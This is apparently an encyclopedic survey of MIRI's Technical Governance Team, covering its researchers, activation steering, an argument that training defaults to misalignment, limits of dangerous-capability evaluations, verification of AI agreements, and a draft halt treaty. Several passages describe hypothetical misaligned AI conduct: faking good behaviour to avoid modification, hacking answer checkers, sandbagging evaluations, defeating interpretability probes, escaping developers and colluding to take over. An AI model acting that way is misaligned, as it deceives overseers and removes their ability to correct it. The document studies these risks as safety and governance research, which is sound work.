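# Researchers of MIRI's Technical Governance Team and their public writing

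## Who the researchers are and their early writing

The Technical Governance Team is a small research group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its members study the technical side of regulating artificial intelligence (AI), and they favour an internationally enforced stop to developing the most advanced AI. The best-known are Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and Lisa Thiergart, who founded the team and has since left.

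Their writing uses several recurring terms. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers, or humanity, did not intend. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and the number used to train a model measures the scale of the training run. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. A halt is a global moratorium on developing the most capable ("frontier") AI systems until there is justified confidence that development can resume safely. In MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the team distinguished the halt from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to carry out a halt, which governments could build before deciding on one.

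### MIRI's turn to policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute took up the alignment problem, which is how to build such a system so that it does what its makers intend. Its main research was a theoretical programme called "agent foundations" from 2013 and a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that the 2017 push had "largely failed".

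The *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* gave two reasons for MIRI's change of course. The first was that its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of them more than they had expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence. The second reason was that the public and policymakers were taking warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive, described a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer opened by asking those present for their probability of doom. MIRI therefore made an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI its first objective, with building the off switch as the fallback if governments lacked the will for a moratorium. Bourgon wrote that such efforts "seem very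 unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated the message for a wider audience. In May, MIRI (2024) listed technical governance research, policy and communications among the priorities it now ranked above technical alignment.

Thiergart, then MIRI's research manager, disagreed with part of this in a footnote to the update. She accepted that a push on policy could help in the short term but thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage. She wanted technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards and sound ways to regulate by metrics. She also wanted arguments, ideally with empirical grounding, for government science advisers and decision-makers at AI companies, whereas MIRI was planning philosophical arguments for the public. She thought substantial regulatory success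 within one to three years was a poor bet.

The team she founded in February 2024 looks much like what she had asked for. MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* page lists four areas of work: international coordination, security standards for frontier developers, the ability to shut dangerous development down, and regulation. In June, MIRI (2024) reported that the team's first products included comments to the US standards agency NIST and to four senators who had proposed a framework for AI risks. By its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI was citing the team's output as an example of what donations pay for, where it had once cited alignment papers.

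### How they came to governance

Thiergart earned a degree in computer science at the Technical University of Munich, then did graduate study in machine learning and robotics at Georgia Tech. She came to alignment through MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and worked there under Alex Turner. MIRI hired her in the summer of 2023. Her MATS page now lists her with a taskforce on AI security.

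Barnett has a master's degree in physics from the University of Otago and published research on quantum optics and quantum fluids. He was in the first MATS cohort and then worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI on reward learning, which tries to have machines learn what people want them to pursue. He joined MIRI in December 2022 to do technical alignment. MIRI's *Peter Barnett* page gives his title as founding researcher.

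Scher graduated from Pitzer College in 2022 with a degree in psychology and organised student groups at the Claremont Colleges. According to MIRI, he began independent alignment research at MATS in the summer of 2023 and later managed four teams in another mentoring programme. Those teams worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user. He joined the governance team in July 2024 and focuses on verification.

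Abecassis took the most unusual route. He studied symbolic systems at Stanford, became a commercial game designer, and was lead designer of the strategy game Teamfight Tactics from inception through launch. He then studied US-China competition as a MATS scholar, with Thiergart as his mentor.

Three more names appear on the later papers. As of May 2026, MIRI's *Team* page lists Naci Cankaya as a technical governance researcher, Brian Abeyta as a researcher, and Robi Rahman as a data scientist.

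### Activation steering

At MATS, Thiergart worked with Turner and others on a way to change what a language model writes without retraining it. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes on a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that simple arithmetic on these numbers can shift the model's output in a chosen direction.

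The recipe is short. The researcher picks two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", runs the model on each, and records the activations at one layer. Subtracting one set from the other gives a steering vector. When the model processes a new prompt, the researcher multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it at the same layer:

h′ = h + c (h₊ − h₋)

Here h stands for the ordinary activations, h₊ and h₋ for those from the two contrasting prompts, and c for the strength. The model's weights don't change. Subramani and colleagues (2022) had earlier found steering vectors by optimisation, whereas the newer method needed only a pair of prompts and a few runs of the model.

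Most of the first experiments used GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With the love-minus-hate vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with affection instead of abuse. A vector from a pair of sentences about weddings made it bring up weddings in unrelated text. When the team checked for side effects, they found that the wedding vector made the model better at predicting documents about weddings and hardly worse at predicting others, and barely changed its performance on a test of general facts.

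Later results have been mixed. Rimsky and colleagues, including Turner, averaged the difference over many pairs of prompts to steer Llama 2 on traits such as sycophancy. Tan and colleagues (2024) found that a steering vector's effect varies widely between inputs, and that for some behaviours it has the opposite effect on many inputs. Wu and colleagues found with their 2025 benchmark, AxBench, that prompting the model worked better than the steering methods they compared. The technique has a real effect and takes little compute, but it is far from a dependable way to control what a model does.

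### The argument that misalignment is the default

Thiergart's first job at MIRI included managing the project that produced *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training* (Barnett and Gillen 2024), the most ambitious early work by anyone on the team. Barnett and Jeremy Gillen, then a colleague at MIRI, tried to set out a nearly complete case for expecting disaster from powerful AI. They wrote in their own names and said that other MIRI researchers might disagree.

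They began with the scientific work people will want AI to do, on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. They meant AI that does nearly all of this work, since a thirtyfold speed-up leaves humans about 3 per cent of the labour. There are an enormous number of ways to attempt such tasks, and very few succeed. People can describe success without knowing the steps to reach it, and the obstacles are varied and new.

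An AI that can do such work, they argued, must behave roughly as a consequentialist, choosing its actions for the outcomes they lead to. Nobody can store a solution to every obstacle in advance. It is cheaper, and it generalises better, to keep hold of the intended outcome and compute a route around each obstacle as it turns up. They gave this a formal version using mutual information (MI), a measure of how much one variable reveals about another:

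MI(a ; g | s) ≤ ε

In this formula, a is the AI's early actions, s is the later state of the world, g is whether the AI achieved its goal, and ε is a small number. Once an observer knows how things turned out, the actions add almost no information about whether the AI succeeded. With a constraint, once the observer knows the actions and the short-term states, the final outcome adds almost no information about whether the AI kept to it. Chess has both, since the rules constrain the moves and checkmate is an outcome. Barnett and Gillen accepted that real systems would have constraints too, but they expected shallow ones to fail under pressure. For example, an AI banned from making false statements could still mislead by choosing which truths to tell.

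Their next premise was that hard science requires learning during the work. Hodgkin and Huxley could put electrodes inside a nerve cell because someone had noticed that certain squid have very large axons, and nobody could have planned their experiment without that fact. A human could in principle decide what the AI learns next, but they would have to understand both the problem and the gaps in the AI's knowledge, and research would slow to human speed. If the human merely approves the AI's choices, the AI is directing its own learning, and it changes in ways its training never covered.

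The argument depends most on its next step, which concerns how developers make AI. They use what Barnett and Gillen call behavioural training, in which they run a model, score its output and adjust it. Many different internal goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, so developers can't tell from the scores which goal a model has learned. Suppose an AI learns to solve puzzles and its trainers penalise it for hacking the program that checks the answers. Training might instil an aversion to cheating or, equally, a false belief that hacking doesn't work, which the AI will drop when it learns better. An AI that runs a factory might come to value power over the employees for its own sake, because in training that was indistinguishable from managing them well. An AI that understands the training process might also behave well on purpose to avoid modification. Barnett and Gillen listed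 several such gaps and held that any one of them is enough for misalignment.

Barnett and Gillen expected that trying to get useful research out of a misaligned system by watching it closely would be either very dangerous or too little help. Overseers can check some kinds of result, such as a proof, but have trouble judging a choice of research direction, and close supervision removes the speed that made the AI worth using. They gave the example of an assistant that completes four hours' worth of work per request. Making a researcher who works twelve hours a day thirty times faster would take ninety requests a day, so the human would have to think of a new four-hour task every eight minutes.

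The last step in the argument is that misalignment leads to catastrophe. Resources and power help with almost any goal, so a powerful misaligned AI would compete with people, who are also among the few things that could stop it. The severity of the result depends on the kind of error in the goal. A goal that is slightly wrong everywhere may do limited harm, but one that leaves a few important dimensions unspecified is worse, because strong optimisation can push those dimensions to extremes. The authors said they were unsure how events would unfold. In forum comments, Barnett has also rejected the idea that AI replacing humanity would resemble one generation succeeding another. His best guess was that such AIs would have no morally relevant experience and would leave the universe "morally empty".

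The paper closes by asking AI developers for several things, first to stop trying to build powerful AI by behavioural training. Barnett and Gillen did not expect anyone to listen. Earlier in the paper they wrote that they knew of no way, without a powerful aligned AI, to stop a careless developer from releasing a misaligned one, and that they would welcome being wrong. Barnett has spent the years since working on an approach that does not depend on an aligned AI, a halt that governments enforce.

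### Objections and replies

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe* makes a conceptual argument from examples and analogies, with no experiments, and acknowledges that some sections probably contain mistakes. The discussion under it on the forum LessWrong shows where readers stopped accepting the argument.

One commenter disputed the link between science and dangerous goals, pointing out that a chess program searches hard for winning moves but has no goals beyond the board. The commenter argued that if trainers reward an AI for good scientific output, by criteria that ignore later effects on the world, it might likewise learn to produce designs without steering the future, and that this would be simpler to learn. The authors agreed for formal proof search, where people can specify exactly what counts as a solution. They disagreed for a fusion rocket or a cancer drug,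 since a good rocket design is one that works when somebody builds it. They also conceded, as a partial loophole, that an AI might optimise for a hypothetical world that resembles the real one closely enough to define the task. Neither side had evidence on the empirical question of whether training would produce that kind of AI.

Another reader found the section on training speculative and doubted that the problems would arise in practice. One of the authors replied that the problems were better understood as reasons why behaviour does not settle what the goal is, and gave the example of habits that people have but do not endorse. This defence seems right, but it supports a weaker claim than the paper's title, because training could fail to determine a goal and still produce one that is not disastrous.

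The same reader had some hope that activation engineering, Thiergart's old field, which includes steering, might reveal when a model is deliberately underperforming or help train it out of doing so. The author replied that such measurements are noisy, and that an AI might learn to defeat them unless researchers understood what they were measuring. The author added that it would be very useful to demonstrate that changing activations during training fixes serious unwanted behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

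On supervision, the two argued about whether a misaligned AI could tell which of its results humans were able to check. The reader imagined scientists on an island who learn a new subfield and can't tell whether a given result has just been published on the mainland or is slightly beyond the frontier. The author agreed about results near the frontier, but argued that the research that matters is well past it, where the islanders could guess that nobody had got so far and keep their best ideas to themselves.

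A longer dispute concerned AI takeover. A critic argued that if AI capabilities rise gradually, misaligned AIs would for a long time do better by trading and obeying the law than by fighting. They could legally grow far richer than people, and they would have their own reasons to protect property rights. The paper's defenders answered that AIs would obey the law while they had to, but if they could take over together, they would have little reason to keep sharing with humans. The critic doubted that the AIs would form a single coalition at all. This objection leaves more of the paper's argument intact than any of the others, because it accepts misalignment and disputes only that catastrophe would follow, which the paper covered most briefly.

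In a later comment on *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training*, Gillen stood by the arguments but thought he could cut at least half the words. He regretted that the chapters on consequentialism kept people from reaching the one on training. Research on controlling misaligned AI still looked to him "like largely a waste of time", though the field's growth made him wonder whether he was wrong. In *After finishing MATS 2, I believed this*, he traced the argument to a mistake of his own. He had reasoned that language models are useful without being goal-directed, so people could exploit that usefulness safely. He had missed that usefulness beyond the human level requires a model of which actions lead to which outcomes.

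*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, later made a more careful version of the objection. It accepts that strange motives could prove catastrophic in very powerful systems, but argues that they are less of a concern in AIs of intermediate ability, the ones that might help with safety research, because nobody needs to give those AIs long-term goals that would be safe under extreme optimisation. Barnett and Gillen would have to answer that useful research already requires such goals, which is the same dispute as in the rocket and chess examples.

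### Early views on strategy and advocacy

Scher's early public writing was more about strategy than theory. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he asked how OpenAI's superalignment team, announced in July 2023, would work with the rest of the field, and which evaluations and interpretability problems outsiders should take on for it. The team meant to use AI to do alignment research, which Barnett and Gillen named as the most prominent example of the kind of plan they were warning about. Scher worried instead that OpenAI was making itself "a single point of failure in existential security".

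Barnett was uneasy about activism. In early 2024, within weeks of MIRI announcing that public communication was now a top priority, he commented online on the AI Safety Camp, a low-cost programme for newcomers that he had attended in 2021. He thought the camp was probably good on balance. But three of the four projects in its stream on stopping uncontrollable AI seemed to him to be about communication, politics or advocacy, and he feared that doing such work carelessly would make people in AI safety "seem crazy, uninformed, or careless". He added that newcomers might not realise how far some of the views were from the field's mainstream.

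He wrote that people should be free to advocate, so long as they thought about the effects on others. He would have been more comfortable with projects that tried to understand a question before campaigning on it, and suggested a report on how lawyers and programmers could stop AI companies from using their data, instead of trying to start an underground coalition. By 2026 he was himself publicly calling for a stop to AI escalation.

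## The first governance papers, 2024 to mid-2025

The team's first substantial papers examined how far anyone can trust tests for dangerous abilities in AI and how governments could check on each other's AI projects.

### What tests can show

By 2024 the largest AI companies had built their safety plans around evaluations, which are tests of whether a model can help with things like hacking or designing biological weapons. Barnett and Thiergart described the usual procedure in *Declare and Justify* (2024). Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design simpler "proxy" tasks to stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the company holds it back or adds safeguards. Otherwise, the company assumes the model is safe to release.

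A test score sets a lower limit on a model's ability but not an upper one, because a model that fails may have an ability that the evaluators did not find a way to bring out. The pair's second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), gave an example. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of the software flaws of one type. The researchers of Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It exploited 71 per cent of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

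How much this matters depends on the danger. If the danger is people misusing the model, evaluators only have to be better than the attackers at drawing out what it can do, and a company can give them an advantage, such as a version without safety training. They lose that advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If the danger is a misaligned AI acting on its own, evaluators would have to find the true limit of its abilities, because the AI might use ones they had missed. It might also do badly on the tests on purpose. Some researchers have proposed training a model on correct answers to make it show what it can do, but nobody has correct answers for a kind of attack that no human has discovered.

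Companies also use evaluations to predict whether the next model will be dangerous, by looking for "precursor" abilities that they expect to appear well before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart accepted that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write code with hidden back doors, but they knew of no way to show that such a gap exists in general. A precursor and a dangerous ability could appear together if the same change in training produces both. Forecasters will also struggle to build a track record if only a few generations of models come before a dangerous one.

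*Declare and Justify* listed ten assumptions behind all this, three about existing models and seven about future ones. Barnett and Thiergart wanted regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and defend them to outside experts. They wanted development to stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the developer couldn't justify the assumptions. They thought nobody could currently justify several of the assumptions, including the ones about precursors, so a regulator who agreed with them would have to halt frontier development at once.

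A critic could fairly object that no developer can meet this standard, and Barnett and Thiergart admitted that they had no adequate replacement for evaluations. In the meantime, they recommended outside audits with the same access that developers have, cautious red lines, much better cybersecurity, monitoring for misalignment, and more research. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly argues that people should substantiate their claims about an AI system, but it would have assessors vary the evidence they require according to how severe and reversible an error would be and what the alternatives are. For systems that might cause extinction, assessors could well end up applying Barnett and Thiergart's standard.

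### Checking an international agreement

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement. They assumed that a cheating state would be willing to spend billions of dollars and would have physical access to its own chips. They also assumed worldwide political will like that of the US after 9/11. According to the contribution statement, Thiergart led the research and came up with the initial ideas and directions, while Scher did most of the writing and analysis.

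They grouped the mechanisms by what might need checking under an agreement, and estimated how long each would take to design and put in place. They described their assumptions as very optimistic and had low confidence in most of the estimates.

An agreement would first need to establish where the AI chips are. Governments could start with simple methods. Each country would declare its data centres, inspectors would count the chips, and cameras and guarded exits would stop anyone from removing them. Most of this could begin within a year or two. New chips are easier to track than the millions already in use, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, which are hard to tell from ordinary ones. A less intrusive method would have each chip reply to signals from servers around the world, since a quick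 reply shows that the chip is near the server. They estimated that this was two to four years away. The main difficulty is that each chip needs a secret key that even a state can't extract, or another computer could reply in its place.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart focused on ruling out large training runs, which they used as a rough proxy for dangerous development. Data centre operators would account for their chips' time until too little remained unexplained to hide a forbidden run. This is hard to calculate because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. A run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP might have used 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a dishonest operator could hide other work in the difference.

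Inspectors could confirm a declared job by re-running small parts of it in a data centre that both countries trust. Somebody would first have to build that data centre, and both countries would have to believe that nobody in the supply chain had planted a back door in its chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this would take one to five years.

For the near term, they thought limiting the connections between chips was more promising. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange gradients, the large sets of corrections that update it, while producing text with a finished model requires far less data transfer. Inspectors could therefore require chips to be grouped into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and slow links to the outside. Models running on the pods could still answer users' questions, but the pods could not efficiently join a large training run.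 This needs only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors never have to see any code. However, the limits might also block images and video, and better methods of training across distant sites could make them ineffective.

Outside measurements of power use or chip activity are easier to fool. Suppose that training uses 40 per cent of a chip's capacity and running a model uses 20 per cent. A cheat could slow training to 20 per cent so that it looks like running a model. This would take twice the time or twice the chips, which a determined state could manage. Inspectors would do better if they could read the code briefly, record what permitted work looks like, and compare later measurements with that record.

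The most flexible option, called FlexHEG (for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), is a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip and a small secure processor. The processor would monitor or restrict what the chip does, and tampering with the enclosure would destroy the chip. Governments could change the rules later without replacing the hardware. Scher and Thiergart estimated that the main design would take two to five years.

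Countries might also want to test each other's models, and would need to know that the developer had submitted the right one. A chip could run the test in a sealed-off environment, compute a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and code, and sign the fingerprint with its key. Inspectors would compare this with the fingerprint of the model in use. Nvidia's H100 chips already offered such an environment, but only for one chip at a time, and Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks. Scher and Thiergart estimated that the method would take one to four years to develop. Even a perfect version would prove only that the right model had been tested, and they cited *Declare and Justify* among the works on the limits of such tests.

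The remaining mechanisms would suit many kinds of agreement. Within a year, and without new technology, governments could protect whistleblowers and let inspectors interview staff. In one to four years, an AI that both sides trust might be able to examine secret code and report only whether the code complied. Countries could also agree to build AIs that refuse to help break treaties. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this would take "1–100? years", because for very advanced systems it may be as hard as alignment.

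Scher and Thiergart concluded that countries could probably verify many agreements, even soon, though most of the mechanisms need years of research. Access can often make up for missing technology. For example, a government that lets foreign inspectors read its code has less need for special chips. Scher and Thiergart assumed strong political will, so they left open the hardest political question, which is whether any government would allow such access. They also warned that monitoring might have to cover sites with only hundreds or low thousands of chips, and that their mechanisms would probably not withstand superintelligent AI.

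Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reached similar conclusions from a literature review and 18 expert interviews. They proposed six layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. A full version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to get past all of them to cheat. They found that the methods that rely on people were the closest to ready, and expected that states could get around the technical ones until research had advanced considerably. They considered only the use of thousands of chips for several months, which leaves out the small sites that worried Scher and Thiergart. They also warned that verification could expose secrets or concentrate power.

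Scher and Thiergart drew on the other group's forthcoming work and thanked three of its authors for discussion or feedback, so the agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had worked independently.

### Four scenarios

In a May 2025 research agenda for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, Barnett and Scher explained why they wanted a halt. They sorted about 400 research questions under four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI.

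In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the off switch together and eventually use it. The halt might begin with an emergency, such as an AI escaping from its developer. Governments would contain the danger, pause development for months or years, and use that time to set up a moratorium that could last decades. In the US National Project, the American government races to build ASI and uses it to control AI development everywhere. The agenda traces this idea to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In Light-Touch, private companies continue to compete with little interference, as they do now. In Threat of Sabotage, the great powers hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to attack them.

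Barnett and Scher rated each scenario for four dangers: loss of control to misaligned AI, misuse, war between great powers, and "lock-in", meaning lasting bad values or a permanent authoritarian regime.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
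| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

They preferred the halt mainly because it would give researchers time to learn how to control ASI before anyone built it. The National Project would have to keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid a war, and keep control of AIs that were rapidly improving themselves, and then turn its advantage into world leadership without becoming a tyranny. They thought Light-Touch could not last, because governments would step in once AI mattered enough to national security. Threat of Sabotage would work only while rivals could see and reliably disrupt each other's projects. They acknowledged that a government could abuse an off switch too, but saw less danger in a treaty with the same rules for everyone than in one country imposing a halt on the rest.

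The ratings are judgements based on the descriptions, not calculations. The halt's low scores also seem to apply only to a halt that works. Barnett and Scher listed "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, but the ratings don't appear to include the risk that governments never agree to a halt or that one of them cheats.

In an appendix, Barnett and Scher listed the premises they expected readers to dispute. They began with the political and technical feasibility of the halt, as many critics would. They also claimed that an American ASI would be about as bad as a Chinese one, because they expected either to be misaligned and cause extinction. Someone who thinks alignment is manageable would reject that claim, see the National Project as much safer, and care a great deal about who wins. Barnett and Scher expected defence to fail often, especially against biological weapons. Supporters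 of "defensive acceleration", who want to develop protective technology faster than weapons, would disagree. The two also assumed that AI will go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than a decade. If it takes much longer, a lightly regulated world has more time to adapt.

The off switch depends on fewer of these premises than the halt does. To widen the off switch's appeal, Barnett and Scher argued that a government that doubts the danger of misalignment might still want to be able to shut down an AI that terrorists had stolen. The off switch still has to be technically possible, and it requires much the same monitoring as the halt.

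### Deterrence by sabotage

Earlier in 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had published the best-known version of the sabotage scenario, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argued that no great power would let a rival build ASI without intervening, and that states could turn this into stable deterrence by threatening to sabotage each other's dangerous projects. In April, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* compared the proposal with established theory about what makes deterrence work. Abecassis evidently wrote the post, since Hendrycks later replied to him by name on its main arguments.

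Abecassis set out seven conditions. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line, and its rival must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The rival must have both the capability and the will to carry out its threat, and the state must believe the rival has both. The threatened harm must outweigh what the state hopes to gain, and the state must consider harms and benefits when it decides.

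Abecassis thought the red line was the biggest problem. Hendrycks had suggested drawing it at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis considered this far too late, because progress from that point might be too fast for anyone to respond. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. An earlier line based on what AI can do would be hard to place, because a model that is better at programming in general is probably also better at AI research, and even its developers can't predict how good it will be. The threats were also meant to persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis pointed out that this is circular, since states would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threats.

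He also doubted that sabotage could do more than cause delay. Developers who discover tampering can go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other and both kept going. A state that expects to end up either dominating the world or destroyed would accept a delay, so its rival would have to threaten targets beyond AI, with a much greater risk of escalation. He was less sure how leaders would weigh the risks, since the likelihood of failure might hold them back or fear of a rival might make them reckless.

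Abecassis did not object to threats as such, and the post opens with Yudkowsky's 2023 call for countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He wanted the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where other countries could see a violation and act in time. Deterrence would then prevent advanced AI altogether, though it would also delay some of its benefits.

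Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in September with *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They said that most projections put months to years between automated research and ASI, which is long enough to respond. They also denied that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated, without giving an exact threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. They argued that sabotage helps even against a state determined to build ASI, because that state must divert resources from research to protection. Other critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, had said that MAIM lacked the reliable retaliation of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM doesn't need retaliation, because states would strike before a project succeeded.

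On delay, they require less of MAIM than Abecassis did. They hope it will hold off ASI for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better, and they accept that earlier red lines may be necessary. To address the circularity, they would start with espionage, which they consider easy because security at most AI laboratories is so lax. MAIM therefore depends on laboratories remaining easy to spy on.

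### Security Level 5

Since leaving the team, Thiergart has worked on making US laboratories much harder to spy on. She focuses on Security Level 5, the top of a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, so that they can protect their systems against the most capable states.

Unlike a halt, Security Level 5 would let frontier development continue and make the results harder to steal. Work on security and work on a halt still overlap. Scher and Thiergart had listed strong protection for model weights among the things to start early, because it could take many years and because confining a model to a few known sites may be the only way to monitor how people use it. Barnett and Scher said good security reduces every danger they were worried about. But a country can't keep a lead that its rivals can steal, so good security would also help the US National Project, which they called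 reckless.

In Scher and Thiergart's scheme for an agreement between rivals, the other country must also be able to confirm that the weights are staying where they should, and the security must hold even against the government that runs the data centre. A laboratory protecting itself doesn't have to meet these requirements.

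## The draft agreement to halt AI development, late 2025

In their research agenda, Barnett and Scher had treated a halt as one of four scenarios. Six months later, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the team drafted a halt agreement of fifteen articles and cited precedents from arms control. The paper lists Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Brian Abeyta as equal contributors. They believed the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent ASI if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that the political will to do so did not exist.

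### Who would decide

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could admit others. It would act only by consensus. A technical body under the council would run the inspections and keep the rules up to date. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

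In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) had proposed an international body to monitor AI development and enforce the bans. The November draft relies much more on American and Chinese intelligence services. The draft's technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, because the authors expected each government to insist on checking for itself.

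The consensus rule favours the two founding countries. The council must approve any inspection of a suspected secret site, so either founder could block an inspection on its own territory. Countries outside the council would have no such veto.

### Limits on training and chips

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to submit their code and data in advance and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could continue training a model that predates the agreement, but with no more than 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them.

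DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban starts below what the industry had already reached. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the team argued for low limits because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take.

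Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The number fits the training limits. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the common 16-bit format, and a well-run training job uses perhaps half of that capacity. Sixteen chips therefore deliver:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

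At that speed, 10²² FLOP takes 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, and 10²⁴ takes about four years. Scher and colleagues assumed a faster 8-bit format, which halves both times. Either way, someone with 16 unmonitored chips could reach the lower threshold, but the banned run would be impractical. With 100,000 chips and the 8-bit format, the banned run would take less than three hours.

One commenter thought the limit of 16 chips was too strict and that 64 would be safe enough. The commenter calculated that 16 chips would take almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A member of the team replied that the two of them disagreed mainly about which training runs to prevent, since the agreement is meant to stop runs five hundred times smaller than those.

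Owners would keep their chips and could still use them to run existing models. Inspectors would monitor this use with methods much like those Scher and Thiergart had surveyed. If the inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards.

Finding the existing chips would be harder. Scher and colleagues expected governments to be monitoring all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The smallest would take up to two years. The draft gives governments only 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, so on Scher and colleagues' schedule many clusters would miss the deadline.

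### Enforcement and ending the halt

If a country broke the rules or refused to join, members would first use diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a project, seize its chips or destroy its data centre, even in a country that had never signed. The other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, stop once the danger was over and take no territory, and the council would review the action. Scher and colleagues spelled out these measures because they thought a clear threat deters better. In *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis had listed clear communication as one of his conditions for deterrence.

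A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first. It would remain open to attack if it then tried to build ASI.

The researchers sketched six stages, which they called a hypothetical path and not a recommendation. The American and Chinese governments would start with a joint declaration and early work on tracking chips. They would then tell each other about their data centres and give notice of large training runs. In the third stage, they would test ways of checking compliance while negotiating the limits. The agreement would take effect in the fourth. The world would use the fifth to solve alignment and prepare for the social effects of ASI, and would build ASI safely in the sixth.

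The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggested that it might end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that the methods worked, governments could control misuse, and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed cautiously. They left the details open. Since the council acts by consensus, either founder could keep the halt in place even if the other wanted to end it.

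### Why the draft restricts research

A fixed limit on computation weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cited an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate it would fall 27-fold in three years, and a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. If this continued, people could eventually train dangerous models at home. Scher and colleagues doubted that anyone could monitor home computers and thought it would be wrong to try.

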